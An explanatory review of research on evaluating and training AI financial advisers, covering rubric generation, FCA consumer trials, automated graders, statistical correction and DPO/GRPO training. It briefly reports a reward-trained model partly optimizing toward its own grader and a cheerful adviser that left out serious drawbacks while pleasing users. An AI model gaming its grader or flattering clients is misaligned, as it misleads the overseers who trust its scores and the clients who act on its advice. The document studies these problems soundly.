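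FinAutoRubric clearly scored highest on coverage. The simpler methods usually identified what an answer should include but not the correct figure. In the 58-year-old's case, they might have produced "states the annual cost of the debt" where an expert would write "£2,400", and a grader with only the first criterion could accept a wrong figure stated confidently. FinAutoRubric also did better in rank agreement and average error on BigFinanceBench, but on the other two benchmarks its differences from the best simpler method could have been due to chance.

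An average error of about 20 points is large. An answer that scored 70 on an expert's rubric might well score 50 or 90 on the generated one. The comparison also lacks a second expert rubric for each question. Two experts working separately might differ by only 5 points, or they might also differ by 20, in which case the generated rubrics would be as good as could be expected.

The researchers also checked the rubrics against existing expert grades for answers to ten finance tasks. Grading with the generated rubrics identified the better of two answers in 22 of 26 pairs, compared with 20 of 26 for the best simpler method, but this difference is too small to show which method is better.

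### Which part of the system mattered

To find out what each part contributed, Lee and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the comparison on BigFinanceBench's 50 questions.

| Version | Rank agreement | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.62 | 19.0 | 61% |
| Without the task bank | 0.58 | 18.4 | 56% |
| Without the step that identifies the task | 0.49 | 24.3 | 58% |
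| Without the review loops | 0.52 | 28.5 | 42% |

Removing the task bank, which experts had screened, made little difference. Removing the reviews, which language models carried out, raised the average error by half and cut coverage by almost a third. The experiment cannot show whether the models' checking matters more than the experts' guidance, because no version removed that guidance altogether. The version without the task bank still followed the experts' ten principles, and so did the reviewers in every version that included reviews. The results show that a screened list of criteria adds little once the principles are in place, and that a first draft needs checking.

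The version without the step that identifies the task did poorly for several reasons, so its results are harder to interpret. It failed to produce a usable rubric for 11 of the 50 questions, each of which counted as zero, and it also lost some of the automatic checks.

The task bank helped with some kinds of question more than others. Rank agreement rose by 0.27 for projections from stated assumptions and by 0.24 for comparisons between two ways of valuing a company, but fell slightly for questions that only asked for a figure from a company's accounts. Each group had only a few questions, so these numbers are rough. The pattern is plausible, though, because an expert's general criteria are more useful when the answer depends on a chain of assumptions, as in retirement projections, than when a model only has to look up a figure, which it can do without help.

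### Analysts who compared the rubrics blind

Agreement with an expert rubric is a good measure only if the expert rubric is good. Lee and colleagues therefore asked three experienced analysts to compare the generated and expert rubrics for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they would rather grade with. Across 135 comparisons, the analysts chose the generated rubric 107 times and the expert one 21 times, with 7 ties. All three made the same choice on 23 questions, picking the generated rubric each time.

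The analysts work for LinqAlpha, the firm that developed FinAutoRubric. Hiding the source of each rubric reduces the risk that they favor the firm's product. But the firm's analysts also supplied the questions behind the task bank, so the generated rubrics may still suit that workplace's habits. The analysts could also have told the rubrics apart, because the generated ones divided 100 points into tenths of a point, while the expert ones used whole numbers. A repeat with analysts from other firms would be more convincing.

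The analysts often criticized expert rubrics in Zhang's benchmark for rewarding facts that the question had not asked for. One analyst wanted most of the points to go to the final result, and complained that an answer that stopped halfway could still earn half the marks. Another wanted points for each step, so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong and one mistake would not lose all the points. That analyst preferred the expert rubric on six BigFinanceBench questions, each time because it gave credit for steps that the generated rubric skipped.

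Either preference can be reasonable, depending on the purpose of the test. An advice firm testing a debt calculator may want to award points for each step, because step scores help a programmer find the fault. When the same firm is deciding whether to launch the calculator, it may care only whether the client gets the right recommendation. If nobody specifies which approach to use, a language model that drafts the rubric will make that choice by default.

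### Errors in the tests themselves

Expert rubrics can also contain factual errors, as three of the 45 in the blind comparison did. One, on the restaurant chain Shake Shack, subtracted costs that the requested measure of profit leaves out. Another stated that sales in two of Intel's divisions had fallen in 2024, when both had grown. The third used a figure for Tesla's car sales that appears to come from the wrong quarter. All three came from published benchmarks whose makers had experts review the items before release. A system that answered these questions correctly would have lost marks, and a developer who trusted the score might have changed something that already worked.

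The researchers had confirmed the first two errors before the comparison, but learned of the Tesla error only because analysts noticed it. Two of the three analysts used the research assistant that was available for checking figures, and both pointed out all three errors. The third did not use it and mentioned none of them. This analyst preferred the faulty rubric for Shake Shack because of how it weighted the points, so an experienced reader can evidently approve a rubric for its structure without testing its numbers.

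Lee and colleagues did not make a comparable count of errors in the generated rubrics, so we can't conclude from three in 45 that the experts were less accurate than the models. The analysts found other faults in the generated versions. Some accepted any figure within 1%, wide enough to pass a calculation that used the wrong number of days in the year. Others gave half the points to a minor part of the question.

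A language model drafted the FinChain templates. Xie and colleagues first corrected obvious problems, such as missing inputs, inconsistent units and questions that asked for several answers at once. They then gave the 290 templates to ten reviewers, who found that 29 (10%) still needed correction. The paper calls the reviewers financial experts. Three worked in quantitative finance, and the other seven were academic reviewers, mostly graduate students in subjects such as finance, economics and auditing. The profiles of two of the seven mention only a bachelor's degree.

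Not all 29 templates would have produced wrong answers. Reviewers, who could give a template more than one label, labelled 12 for how they handled numbers, units or rounding, 9 for unclear wording or names, 5 for the wrong formula, 3 for calculation mistakes and 2 for failing on extreme inputs. At most eight templates, or just under 3%, therefore had the wrong formula or a calculation mistake, but problems with units, such as confusing monthly and annual rates, can also make an answer wrong. An error matters more in a template than in a single question because it affects every question the template produces.

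The 29 errors are only the ones reviewers noticed. All ten reviewers checked the first 20 templates, but only one checked each of the other 270. If a single reviewer catches 70% of errors, which is an assumption and not a figure from the study, there were about 41 errors and about 12 remain.

### Where to use the experts' time

These studies better support having experts set the standard and then audit what language models write than having experts write every test. Tests written by experts still contained factual errors, and in the one direct comparison, analysts usually preferred rubrics that language models had written under expert guidance. The studies do not show that a firm can do without experts, because every version of FinAutoRubric relied on principles that experts supplied.

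A rough calculation shows why a firm should audit all its tests, including those written by experts. Suppose the firm needs 500 tests. If a language model drafts them with errors in 10%, as in FinChain, and auditors catch 70% of those errors, 15 faulty tests remain. If experts write all 500 and make errors at the rate of three in 45, about 33 are faulty. This does not prove that audited drafts are better, because the two error rates come from different kinds of test and count different kinds of error. Auditing probably also takes less time than writing, although none of these studies timed both.

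Personal advice needs a different standard from investment research. FinAutoRubric's principles don't cover a client's debts, need for cash or capacity for loss, and its rubrics stay close to the question. That suits an analyst who wants two ratios, but the 58-year-old asks only where to invest, so a model following the same guidance might leave the card debt out of its rubric. Chen and colleagues describe a type of rubric that covers what users expect but never state. An advice firm's planners would need to write those expectations into the guidance, for example that every answer about investing must deal with expensive debt first. An omission from the guidance would affect every rubric the models produce.

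Planners should also keep writing some tests themselves for cases they know cause trouble, such as foreign pensions. For the other tests, auditors should recalculate the expected figures before they judge the wording and points, since a well-organized rubric can distract them from a wrong number. The firm can estimate how many errors the auditors miss by including drafts with known mistakes, as researchers did when they added known cancer cases to a screening clinic's work.

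## Expert graders, automated graders and trials with clients

Once a firm has sound tests, experts or software must mark the AI adviser's answers. Grading doesn't show what clients do with the advice, so finding that out requires a trial in which people read it and then make a choice. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tried expert marking, automated measures and a consumer trial on text from language models, and the results did not agree.

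### Definitions that experts and formulas scored differently

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports two FCA pilots. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 financial terms, such as "annuity", with an example for each. The researchers tried three prompts with each model. Two FCA staff members marked the output of each combination of model and prompt from 1 to 5 for accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of the example.

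Overall, more than 90% of responses scored 4 or 5. But with one prompt, only 82% of GPT-4's definitions scored that well for accuracy, and with another, only 73% of GPT-3.5's did for avoiding jargon. Both models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The pilot's findings about marking methods are more relevant today.

The researchers also applied two automated measures. One compared the meaning of each definition with that of a human-written reference, and the other estimated reading difficulty from sentence length and uncommon words. Neither predicted the staff's total scores. Similarity to the reference correlated weakly with marks for accuracy, and the staff could see the same references when marking. Most of the staff's marks were near the maximum, which left little variation for any measure to predict.

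Ahmed and colleagues then examined 49 cases where staff marks and automated scores clearly differed. In 21 of them, staff gave at least 19 points out of 20 to a definition that was harder to read than the human-written reference. Some of these definitions explained jargon with more jargon. In 15 others, staff gave equally high marks to definitions that differed widely from the reference, which suggests that the similarity measure penalized good answers for being original. Staff gave low marks to seven definitions that were easy to read but oversimplified or childish. The prompt had asked for language suited to an eight-year-old, and one result explained compound interest as multiplying "money fruit". Staff also gave low marks to six definitions that closely resembled the reference.

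The experts caught misleading content that the formulas passed, but they overlooked difficult wording that the readability formula flagged, probably because they already knew the terms. The pilot did not test today's automated graders, which are far more capable than these formulas, so its results don't show how closely such graders would agree with staff. But a better automated grader would not make experts better at judging what the public finds confusing.

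### Checked guidance that led to worse choices

The other pilot showed 9,305 British adults text from a language model. Each played a saver who already had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. They had to choose one of four types of account, and the right answer was a regular saver account.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a page of human-written questions and answers, the same page with a chatbot, or the chatbot alone. The chatbot was a script that offered three follow-up questions. Its answers came from a language model, and the researchers had checked them for accuracy and relevance and selected the best ones.

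| Guidance | Opened the chatbot | Chose the right account |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer page | – | 49% |
| Page and chatbot | 58% | 48% |
| Chatbot only | 74% | 37% |

The 12-point gap between the page and the chatbot alone has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, with about 3,100 people in each group. Part of the gap arose because a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. If those people had guessed at random and the rest had done as well as the page's readers, about 43% of the group would have chosen correctly, which would explain roughly half of the gap. Even among people who clicked at least one follow-up question, only 40% chose the right account.

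The chatbot-only group answered 83% of the questions about savings accounts correctly, compared with 85% for the page's readers. People could evidently understand most of the facts and still fail to apply them to the saver's situation. An expert who checked the chatbot's text for errors would not have predicted this failure, and a comprehension quiz would barely have detected it. Asking people for their opinion of the chatbot would have been even worse, because those who had seen it were more willing to use one for financial decisions in future.

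The trial does not show that chatbots give worse guidance in general, because people could not type their own questions. The chatbot's wording and layout also both differed from the page's, so the researchers could not tell which caused the worse results. A current chatbot that asked about the saver's plans might well do better than the page, but a firm would have to run its own trial to find out.

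Trials can also confirm that a tool works. Bahr, in *FCA*, describes an earlier experiment by the regulator with nearly 3,500 people, in which a simple robo-advice tool significantly improved decisions about repaying debts. Many participants said they would pay more for the tool than it would save them, so the value people placed on the help was again a poor measure of its financial benefit.

### Clients' satisfaction and the quality of advice

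Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied satisfaction more closely in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant read a short description of an investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends, and played that person while talking to an AI adviser. The adviser used Llama-3.1 8B, which was a small model for its time. It first asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks one at a time. The participant then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared the ranking with one based on an expert's scores.

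The adviser identified preferences fairly well for two of the three investor types. It identified 78% of the growth investor's preferences, the same as a human expert, and 82% of the cautious investor's, compared with the expert's 89%. For the risk-taking investor, it identified only 53%, about the same as guessing, while the expert again identified 89%. Some participants had confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the adviser sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what the participant had said. The expert held only nine interviews, so the comparison is rough.

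An adviser that had no information about the investor was little help. Participants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the expert's, where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse. The correlation rose to 0.31 when the adviser could use what it learned in the interview. It was 0.48 if the interview had captured more than half of the preferences and −0.23 if it had not. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that after a bad interview the adviser steered people toward the wrong stocks. They may be right, but a participant who misread the description would probably have given poor answers in the interview and ranked the stocks badly with any adviser.

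Participants could hardly tell the better adviser from the worse one. On a seven-point scale, they rated their overall satisfaction at 5.7 with the personalized adviser and 5.3 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate group compared two personalized advisers, one cheerful and outgoing, the other cautious and conscientious. People's rankings agreed less with the expert's after they talked to the cheerful adviser (0.12 against 0.26), yet they were more willing to use it again. It used more positive language and tended to leave out serious drawbacks. The group had only 31 people, and the researchers did not report testing whether the difference in agreement could be due to chance. Still, nothing in the study suggests that satisfied clients had received better advice.

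A newer model would probably conduct better interviews. The participants' difficulty in judging advice is less likely to disappear, because it comes from their limited knowledge of finance.

### What a trial before launch can test

A useful trial therefore records what people choose. It also needs a comparison group, such as clients who use the firm's existing web page, and a correct answer that experts settle in advance. The FCA's researchers could score people's choices only because they had written a case in which one account was clearly best. If the experts had overlooked something about the saver, the trial would have scored the wrong choice as correct.

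Trials also need many people. The FCA planned for 3,300 in each group to detect a difference of 3.8 percentage points. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many, or about 13,000 per group. A harmful recommendation that affects one client in 1,000 would almost certainly go unnoticed in the averages.

Two other designs address weaknesses in the FCA's. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) gave 285 American adults advice with identical facts, figures and direction but in three different styles, which separates the effect of style from that of content. However, it measured only ratings, including how far people said they would rely on the advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asked people to divide a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between two fictional funds. It then offered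 them a consultation with a professional about applying the same strategy to their own money. Accepting that offer is not a real financial decision, but it is closer to one than a rating is.

Firms can also test with real customers under supervision. In December 2025 the FCA named the first firms in a programme for such tests, including NatWest and Monzo, according to Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* (2025).

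Each trial covers only a few client situations, but an AI adviser may face thousands. A firm can't recruit 3,000 people to test each one, so automated graders will have to mark most of the answers.

### Preparing an automated grader

In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used people at four stages of building a benchmark on large US-listed companies and its grader.

The researchers began with 150 questions written by experts, who also listed the evidence a good answer needed. Experts scored sample answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, and the researchers adjusted the automated grader to match. The remaining gap between the grader's scores and the experts' averaged about 0.4 points. This is not a fair test of the grader, because the researchers had tuned it on the same kind of scores they compared it with.

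Software then expanded the set to 1,400 questions. At this stage a person looked only for obvious failures, such as an answer about the wrong company or one that broke off halfway, and the researchers regenerated 42 answers.

In the next, slower check, a reviewer examined 403 questions individually, along with their reference answers and evidence, and rejected three. Like the audits in the previous section, this one checked the test itself, and a grader cannot make up for its absence.

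Finally, the researchers froze the grader, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fixed instructions, and compared it with a financial expert on 48 answers. The expert did not know which model had written each answer or how the grader had scored it. Their scores matched in 77% of 192 ratings and were within one point of each other in 97%. The grader's relevance scores were 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers could measure this bias only because they had stopped adjusting the grader.

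The 48 answers formed 24 pairs. The expert preferred one answer in 15 pairs, and the grader chose the same one every time. The expert called the other nine pairs ties, but the grader agreed on only two. A firm that uses such a grader to choose between two versions of its adviser should therefore ignore small differences in score. The 15 agreements out of 15 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 82%, and they show agreement with only one expert. Agrawal and colleagues also note that their benchmark does not measure whether advice suits an individual investor.

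### Guidelines and a pass-or-fail gate

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, graded conversations between AI advisers and simulated investors in Chinese funds, which are closer to personal advice. They drafted guidelines with scales and sample judgments, and finance experts audited and revised the guidelines. Two people then independently labelled a pilot set. The researchers used their disagreements to rewrite unclear passages and repeated the pilot until the labels were stable. After the full round of labelling, experts settled the remaining disagreements. Two newcomers also labelled some conversations to check that the guidelines worked for people who had not helped develop them.

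The guidelines treat compliance as a gate. An adviser fails if, at any point in a conversation, it does one of the following:

- guarantees a return or claims there is no risk
- urges risky moves, such as borrowing to invest, without regard to suitability
- invents facts
- pressures the client through fear or greed
- asks for passwords or tells the client to bypass safety checks.

A conversation that fails also scores zero for accuracy and personalization, and an adviser that fails the requirement gets a total score of zero. Under this rule, an adviser that guaranteed the 58-year-old £58,000 would fail the whole conversation instead of losing 8 points.

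A strict gate also makes the grader's mistakes more serious. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable conversations, and one flag is enough to stop a launch. An adviser that behaved perfectly in 1,000 conversations would have less than a 1% chance of passing. An expert should therefore read every flagged conversation before the flag counts. Someone should also read a random sample of the rest, as in selective review.

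All the advisers that Gong and colleagues tested passed the gate, but their other scores show that better-graded advice does not always lead to better investment results. DeepSeek V4 scored 81 for the content of its advice, while a simple program with fixed rules for each type of client scored 56. For the simulated clients' investment results, DeepSeek V4 scored 64.1 and the fixed-rule program scored 64.9. The researchers matched the simulated investors to the overall behavior of 7,199 real ones, but they say this does not replace a study with real investors.

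### Correcting the average grade

An automated grader may still score too generously after all this preparation, as Krumdick and colleagues found, so the firm has to calibrate it against expert grades. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a statistical method for doing so. The corrected average is

average automated grade on all answers + average of (expert grade − automated grade) on the sample

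Suppose an automated grader gives 2,000 answers an average of 82 out of 100. The firm draws another 100 answers at random from the same kinds of client and has both the grader and experts mark them. If the grader's marks are on average 9 points higher than the experts', the firm subtracts 9 from 82 to get a corrected average of 73. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail grades, this method is right on average whatever the size of the two samples, and the same reasoning holds for marks out of 100.

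Any single estimate can still be off, because another 100 answers would have given a slightly different correction. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

√(A²/n + D²/m)

Here A is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the automated grades, and n is the number of answers with only an automated grade. D is the standard deviation of the gaps between expert and automated grades, and m is the number of answers experts graded. If A is 15 points and D is 12, the standard error is √(225/2,000 + 144/100), or about 1.25 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the true average is probably between 70.6 and 75.4.

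Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the sample of answers that experts mark. Having the grader mark 20,000 answers instead of 2,000 would barely narrow the range, whereas quadrupling the number that experts mark would almost halve it. The table shows how the margin of error depends on how much the gap between the grader's marks and the experts' marks varies.

| | 100 expert-marked answers | 400 expert-marked answers |
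|---|---|---|
| Consistent grader (D = 5) | ±1.2 | ±0.8 |
| Grader in the example (D = 12) | ±2.4 | ±1.3 |
| Erratic grader (D = 18) | ±3.6 | ±1.9 |
| Expert marks alone (spread of 15) | ±2.9 | ±1.5 |

A firm can correct for an automated grader that is always 9 points too high once it has measured the bias, but an erratic grader can make the firm's estimate less precise than it would be without the automated grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids this by giving the automated grades less weight when they add little information. With very few expert marks, even the refined method can do worse than using those marks alone, and the paper's software requires at least 15 of them.

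The range is often wider for pass rates, which matter more for a launch decision. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the 2,000 answers, but on the 100 that experts also graded, it wrongly passes eight and wrongly fails two. The corrected pass rate is 84%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A firm that requires 85% could not tell whether its adviser had met the standard.

Correction is just as important when comparing two versions of an adviser. If a new version writes longer answers and the grader favors length, its average grade will rise even if the advice is no better. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ordinary tests on uncorrected grades found differences that did not exist, while corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate. The firm needs expert marks for both versions because the grader's bias may differ between them.

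The correction applies to the average, not to each answer. An automated grader might score answers about savings 2 points too high and answers about debt 16 points too high. If experts mark equal numbers of both, the average correction is 9 points, but a firm whose clients ask about savings 80% of the time and debt the rest should subtract only 4.8. Subtracting 9 from every answer would also leave the debt scores 7 points too high. Experts should mark enough answers of each important kind for the firm to correct them separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that choosing how many responses of each type experts mark can narrow the margin of error.

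### When the experts disagree

So far, the correction has relied on the expert's grades being correct. If one expert marks all 100 answers and is 5 points more lenient than other planners, the corrected average will be 5 points too high, and the standard error will not reflect this bias.

Differences of this size are common. In *ICBCBench* (2026), finance experts who graded the same research reports differed by an average of 15 points. For comparison, scores from the generated rubrics in the previous section differed from those of expert rubrics by about 20 points. The comparison is loose because the first gap comes from different graders and the second from different rubrics.

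Several studies have compared experts with each other and with automated graders. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) used three analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and a panel of three language models for 4,052 yes-or-no style judgments about financial reports. The table also includes results from Akyürek and colleagues and from Gong and colleagues. The studies measure agreement differently, so only the two figures within each row can be compared with each other.

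| | Between experts or trained markers | Between people and automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| *ICBCBench* | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gong and colleagues, compliance | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Gong and colleagues, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Gong and colleagues, personalization | 0.93 | 0.75 |

In the top three rows, the automated grader agrees with an expert at least as well as another expert does. Even closer agreement is probably possible, although *ICBCBench* describes this level as the ceiling set by the experts. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.64 rather than 1 only because each expert makes independent random errors, a perfect grader's scores would correlate with each expert's at the square root of 0.64, or 0.80. A grader that reaches 0.64 is about as unreliable as another expert.

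The automated graders in *ICBCBench* differed by only 6 points on average. That consistency is useful for comparing advisers, but the scores could still be wrong, because similar models may make the same mistakes. Averaging the models' scores wouldn't remove any bias they share, though averaging several experts' scores does cancel out some of their individual errors.

People agreed far more closely in Gong and colleagues' study, probably because of the repeated work on the guidelines. The automated grader agreed with people less closely than they agreed with each other. Even its figures may be too high, since for a related grader the researchers measured agreement on the same 300 conversations they had used to refine it. The two newcomers also agreed almost perfectly on compliance and accuracy, but only at 0.74 on personalization, much like the automated grader. It seems harder to write guidelines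 for judging whether advice fits a particular client than for judging whether it breaks a rule.

Close agreement still isn't proof that the marks are right, because everyone may be following guidelines that leave out something important, such as debt.

Automated graders can help find the hard cases. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three models disagreed with each other on 616 judgments, and the analysts had also disagreed with each other on 60% of those. A firm could send such answers to several experts and have one expert check a random sample of the rest. It still needs that sample because the majority of the models disagreed with the majority of the analysts on about one judgment in ten.

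For some questions, adding more experts will not produce a single right answer. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) examined 137 financial models of 65 companies. Professionals had independently built two or three models for each company, which were graded against each other. The median score was 0.33 out of 1, and 93% of pairs scored below 0.70. The professionals disagreed most about quantities that depend on judgment.

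An advice firm should therefore grade facts and judgments differently. The yearly interest on the 58-year-old's card debt is £2,400, and any other figure is wrong. But competent planners might recommend putting anything from 40% to 60% of the money left after clearing the debt into stocks. If the firm accepts only one planner's 45%, it will mark down sound advice. It could instead ask several planners for the range they would defend, and mark an answer wrong only if it falls outside that range or ignores a fact about the client.

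## Experts who supply training examples, preferences and rewards

Firms can use expert judgment to train an AI adviser as well as to evaluate it. They can fine-tune a language model on answers that planners wrote, on planners' choices between pairs of answers, or on scores from criteria that planners set. The case of the 58-year-old with card debt shows what a planner must do for each method and what the model can learn from it.

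### Three ways to train on a planner's judgment

In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, a planner writes the answer the model should have given, such as advice to pay off the credit cards, keep some cash for emergencies, and then invest the rest. For each word of the answer, the training program shows the model the client's question and the planner's answer up to that point, then adjusts the model to make the planner's next word more probable. The model can learn to make a point it never makes on its own, such as dealing with the debt first, but it also learns the planner's omissions and mistakes. This method also requires the planner to write a full answer for every example.

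Choosing is quicker than writing. Suppose the model drafts one answer that clears the debt and another that invests all £50,000, and the planner prefers the answer that clears the debt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by reducing this quantity, called the loss:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the client's question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. Each ratio therefore shows how many times as likely an answer has become. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 20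 times as likely and the rejected answer a twentieth as likely, the loss falls to 0.44. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, because smaller changes are then enough to lower the loss.

When a planner chooses between two drafts, the model can learn only from the differences between them. If both drafts recommend investing the whole £50,000 and the planner prefers the one with lower fees, the model can learn about fees but not about debt.

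In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The planner contributes the rubric, and an automated grader applies it thousands of times. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

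Suppose four answers to the 58-year-old score 100%, 35%, 25% and 0% on a planner's rubric. The average is 40% and the standard deviation about 37 points, so the advantages are 1.6, −0.1, −0.4 and −1.1. Training makes the complete answer more likely and the other three less likely, even if the answer that scored 35% was right to tell the client to pay off the credit cards.

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model passes one time in ten under a pass-or-fail reward and writes eight answers, all eight fail 43% of the time. Partial credit usually makes the scores differ, so the model can learn from them, but only on points that the rubric covers.

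### Machine-written answers, with and without expert checks

Das, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-Ally*, trained a chatbot for everyday money questions, first by imitation and then on preferences. They collected threads from Reddit and investing forums and turned them into 1,417 short conversations. Three finance and economics undergraduates did most of this work, supervised by a doctoral student in computer science. Two professional financial advisers scored an early batch of 50 conversations. The undergraduates rated each other's work on the last 1,317, and the doctoral student reviewed it last.

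For the preference stage, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and the two advisers validated them. The preferred answers were polite and relevant, while the rejected ones contained sarcasm, stereotypes or misleading claims. With this stage, the final model's politeness score rose from 38 to 52, and its answers became more similar to the reference answers on every measure used. None of these scores measures suitability. A polite answer that ignores the card debt can share most of its words with one that addresses it, and tone may be the easiest thing for a model to learn when so many rejected answers are rude. The published formula also omits π₀, so nothing in it ties the model to its starting point, though this may only be an error in the write-up.

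Das and colleagues compared versions with and without preference training, and with and without a separate program that inferred what the user wanted, but they tested no version without the advisers' checks. To measure what the advisers contributed, they would have had to train another model on GPT-3.5's original answers, with none corrected or rejected.

*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) used experts' published writing instead of their labels. For each of about 19,000 personal-finance questions from Reddit, language models broke down the problem, looked up relevant passages, inferred the user's mood from the wording, and planned and wrote a reply. The passages came from guides such as Investopedia and from research on how people behave with money. Language models also ranked the drafts at each step and kept the best. Theerthala then trained a small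 model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the reasoning and replies.

A jury of language models ranked the trained Qwen3-8B's answers to 504 new questions against those of seven other models, most of them larger. It came fourth for relevance and near the top for plausibility, but only around the middle for accuracy. It sometimes invented grant programs or gave outdated tax brackets. Tax was one of its weaker subjects even though about 3,000 of the training examples dealt with it, so more examples of the same kind would probably not solve the problem. Having a planner check the tax figures in the training data might have helped, but the study didn't test this. Its main results also leave out Qwen3-8B before this training, so they don't show how much the new data improved the model.

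*Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (Okochi, Sim and Okada, 2026) reports that a far larger set of machine-generated financial examples, about 9.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), improved scores on finance benchmarks. Because the comparison was with baseline models, it can't show whether examples written by experts would have helped more.

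A firm could also have language models make the choices for preference training. *Fund2Persona* (2026) compared models' choices between two pieces of personalized advice with those of 15 people, five of them finance professionals. The models and the people agreed 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Using the models' choices instead would therefore reverse about one in five of these people's preferences, although the people would probably have disagreed with each other sometimes too.

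### An adviser trained on a reward

*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning at Intuit, an accounting-software company, to advise businesses rather than households. The model reads a summary of a company's revenue, costs, suppliers and recent trends, and recommends one action to raise gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of the goods).

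For each company, the model wrote 12 recommendations, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each one on ten yes-or-no criteria, including whether it cited a figure from the accounts, named a specific supplier or product, and acknowledged the main risk. A separate safety check gave zero to any recommendation that would seriously harm the business, such as closing its main source of revenue. The researchers also deducted points for very long reasoning, because in early runs the reasoning grew until the model's output became unusable.

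After training, the model met an average of 9.51 of the ten criteria, up from 8.46 and more than any commercial model in the comparison. But the researchers used the same grader to train the model and to score it. They acknowledge that the result partly reflects optimization for that grader, so they added an audit that doesn't use it.

The audit estimates what happened to gross profit when companies took similar actions in the past. A different language model assigns each recommendation to one of 60 kinds of action, for example renegotiating with a supplier, and excludes any that fit none of them. The researchers then compare past companies that took the action with companies that took another one. These companies may have differed from the start, since a company that renegotiates may already be in trouble. To adjust for this, the researchers fit one model that predicts how likely each company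 was to take the action and another that predicts its profit growth with and without it. For each past company, they then calculate

(m₁ − m₀) + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the predicted growth with and without the action, e is the predicted chance of taking it, and Y is the actual growth. A is 1 if the company took the action and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a company had a 25% chance of renegotiating, with predicted growth of 6% if it did and 4% if it didn't. It renegotiated and grew by 7%. The predicted benefit is 2 percentage points. The company also grew 1 point more than predicted, and the formula divides this by 0.25 because each company that renegotiated represents four similar ones. That adds 4 points, for a total of 6.

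A single figure is very noisy, so the researchers average the figures for companies with a similar chance of taking the action. They then assign each new recommendation the average for its action among companies like the one being advised. These averages are right if either of the two models is correct, provided the records capture everything that influenced both the decision and the profit. If some companies hired staff because they had just won a large contract that doesn't yet appear in their accounts, the audit will count profit from the contract as profit from hiring.

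| System | Rubric score (out of 10) | Estimated effect on yearly gross-profit growth (percentage points) | Recommendations with a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 9.51 | +2.28 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | +1.04 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.25 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | +0.82 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | +0.28 | 32.0% |
| Same model before training | 8.46 | +1.70 | 19.4% |

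The untrained model came last on the rubric but second in the audit, ahead of every commercial model. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the grader, came third on the rubric and last in the audit. The rankings probably differ because many of the rubric's criteria concern how well a recommendation is presented. Advice can name a supplier, give a figure and acknowledge a risk but still be wrong to follow.

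Training improved the audit result from 1.70 to 2.28 points, but more than half of the trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 existed before training. The reported margins of error are too narrow because they include variation between test runs but not uncertainty in the estimated effects of past actions. The audit is also based only on the kind of action, so advice to raise prices by 3% could receive the same estimate as advice to raise them by 30%.

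No financial experts evaluated the recommendations, and the researchers don't say who wrote the criteria. Comparing the model before and after training shows the effect of the whole reward, but not whether an expert's criteria would have worked better or what the safety gate added, because every reported training run used the same rubric and gate.

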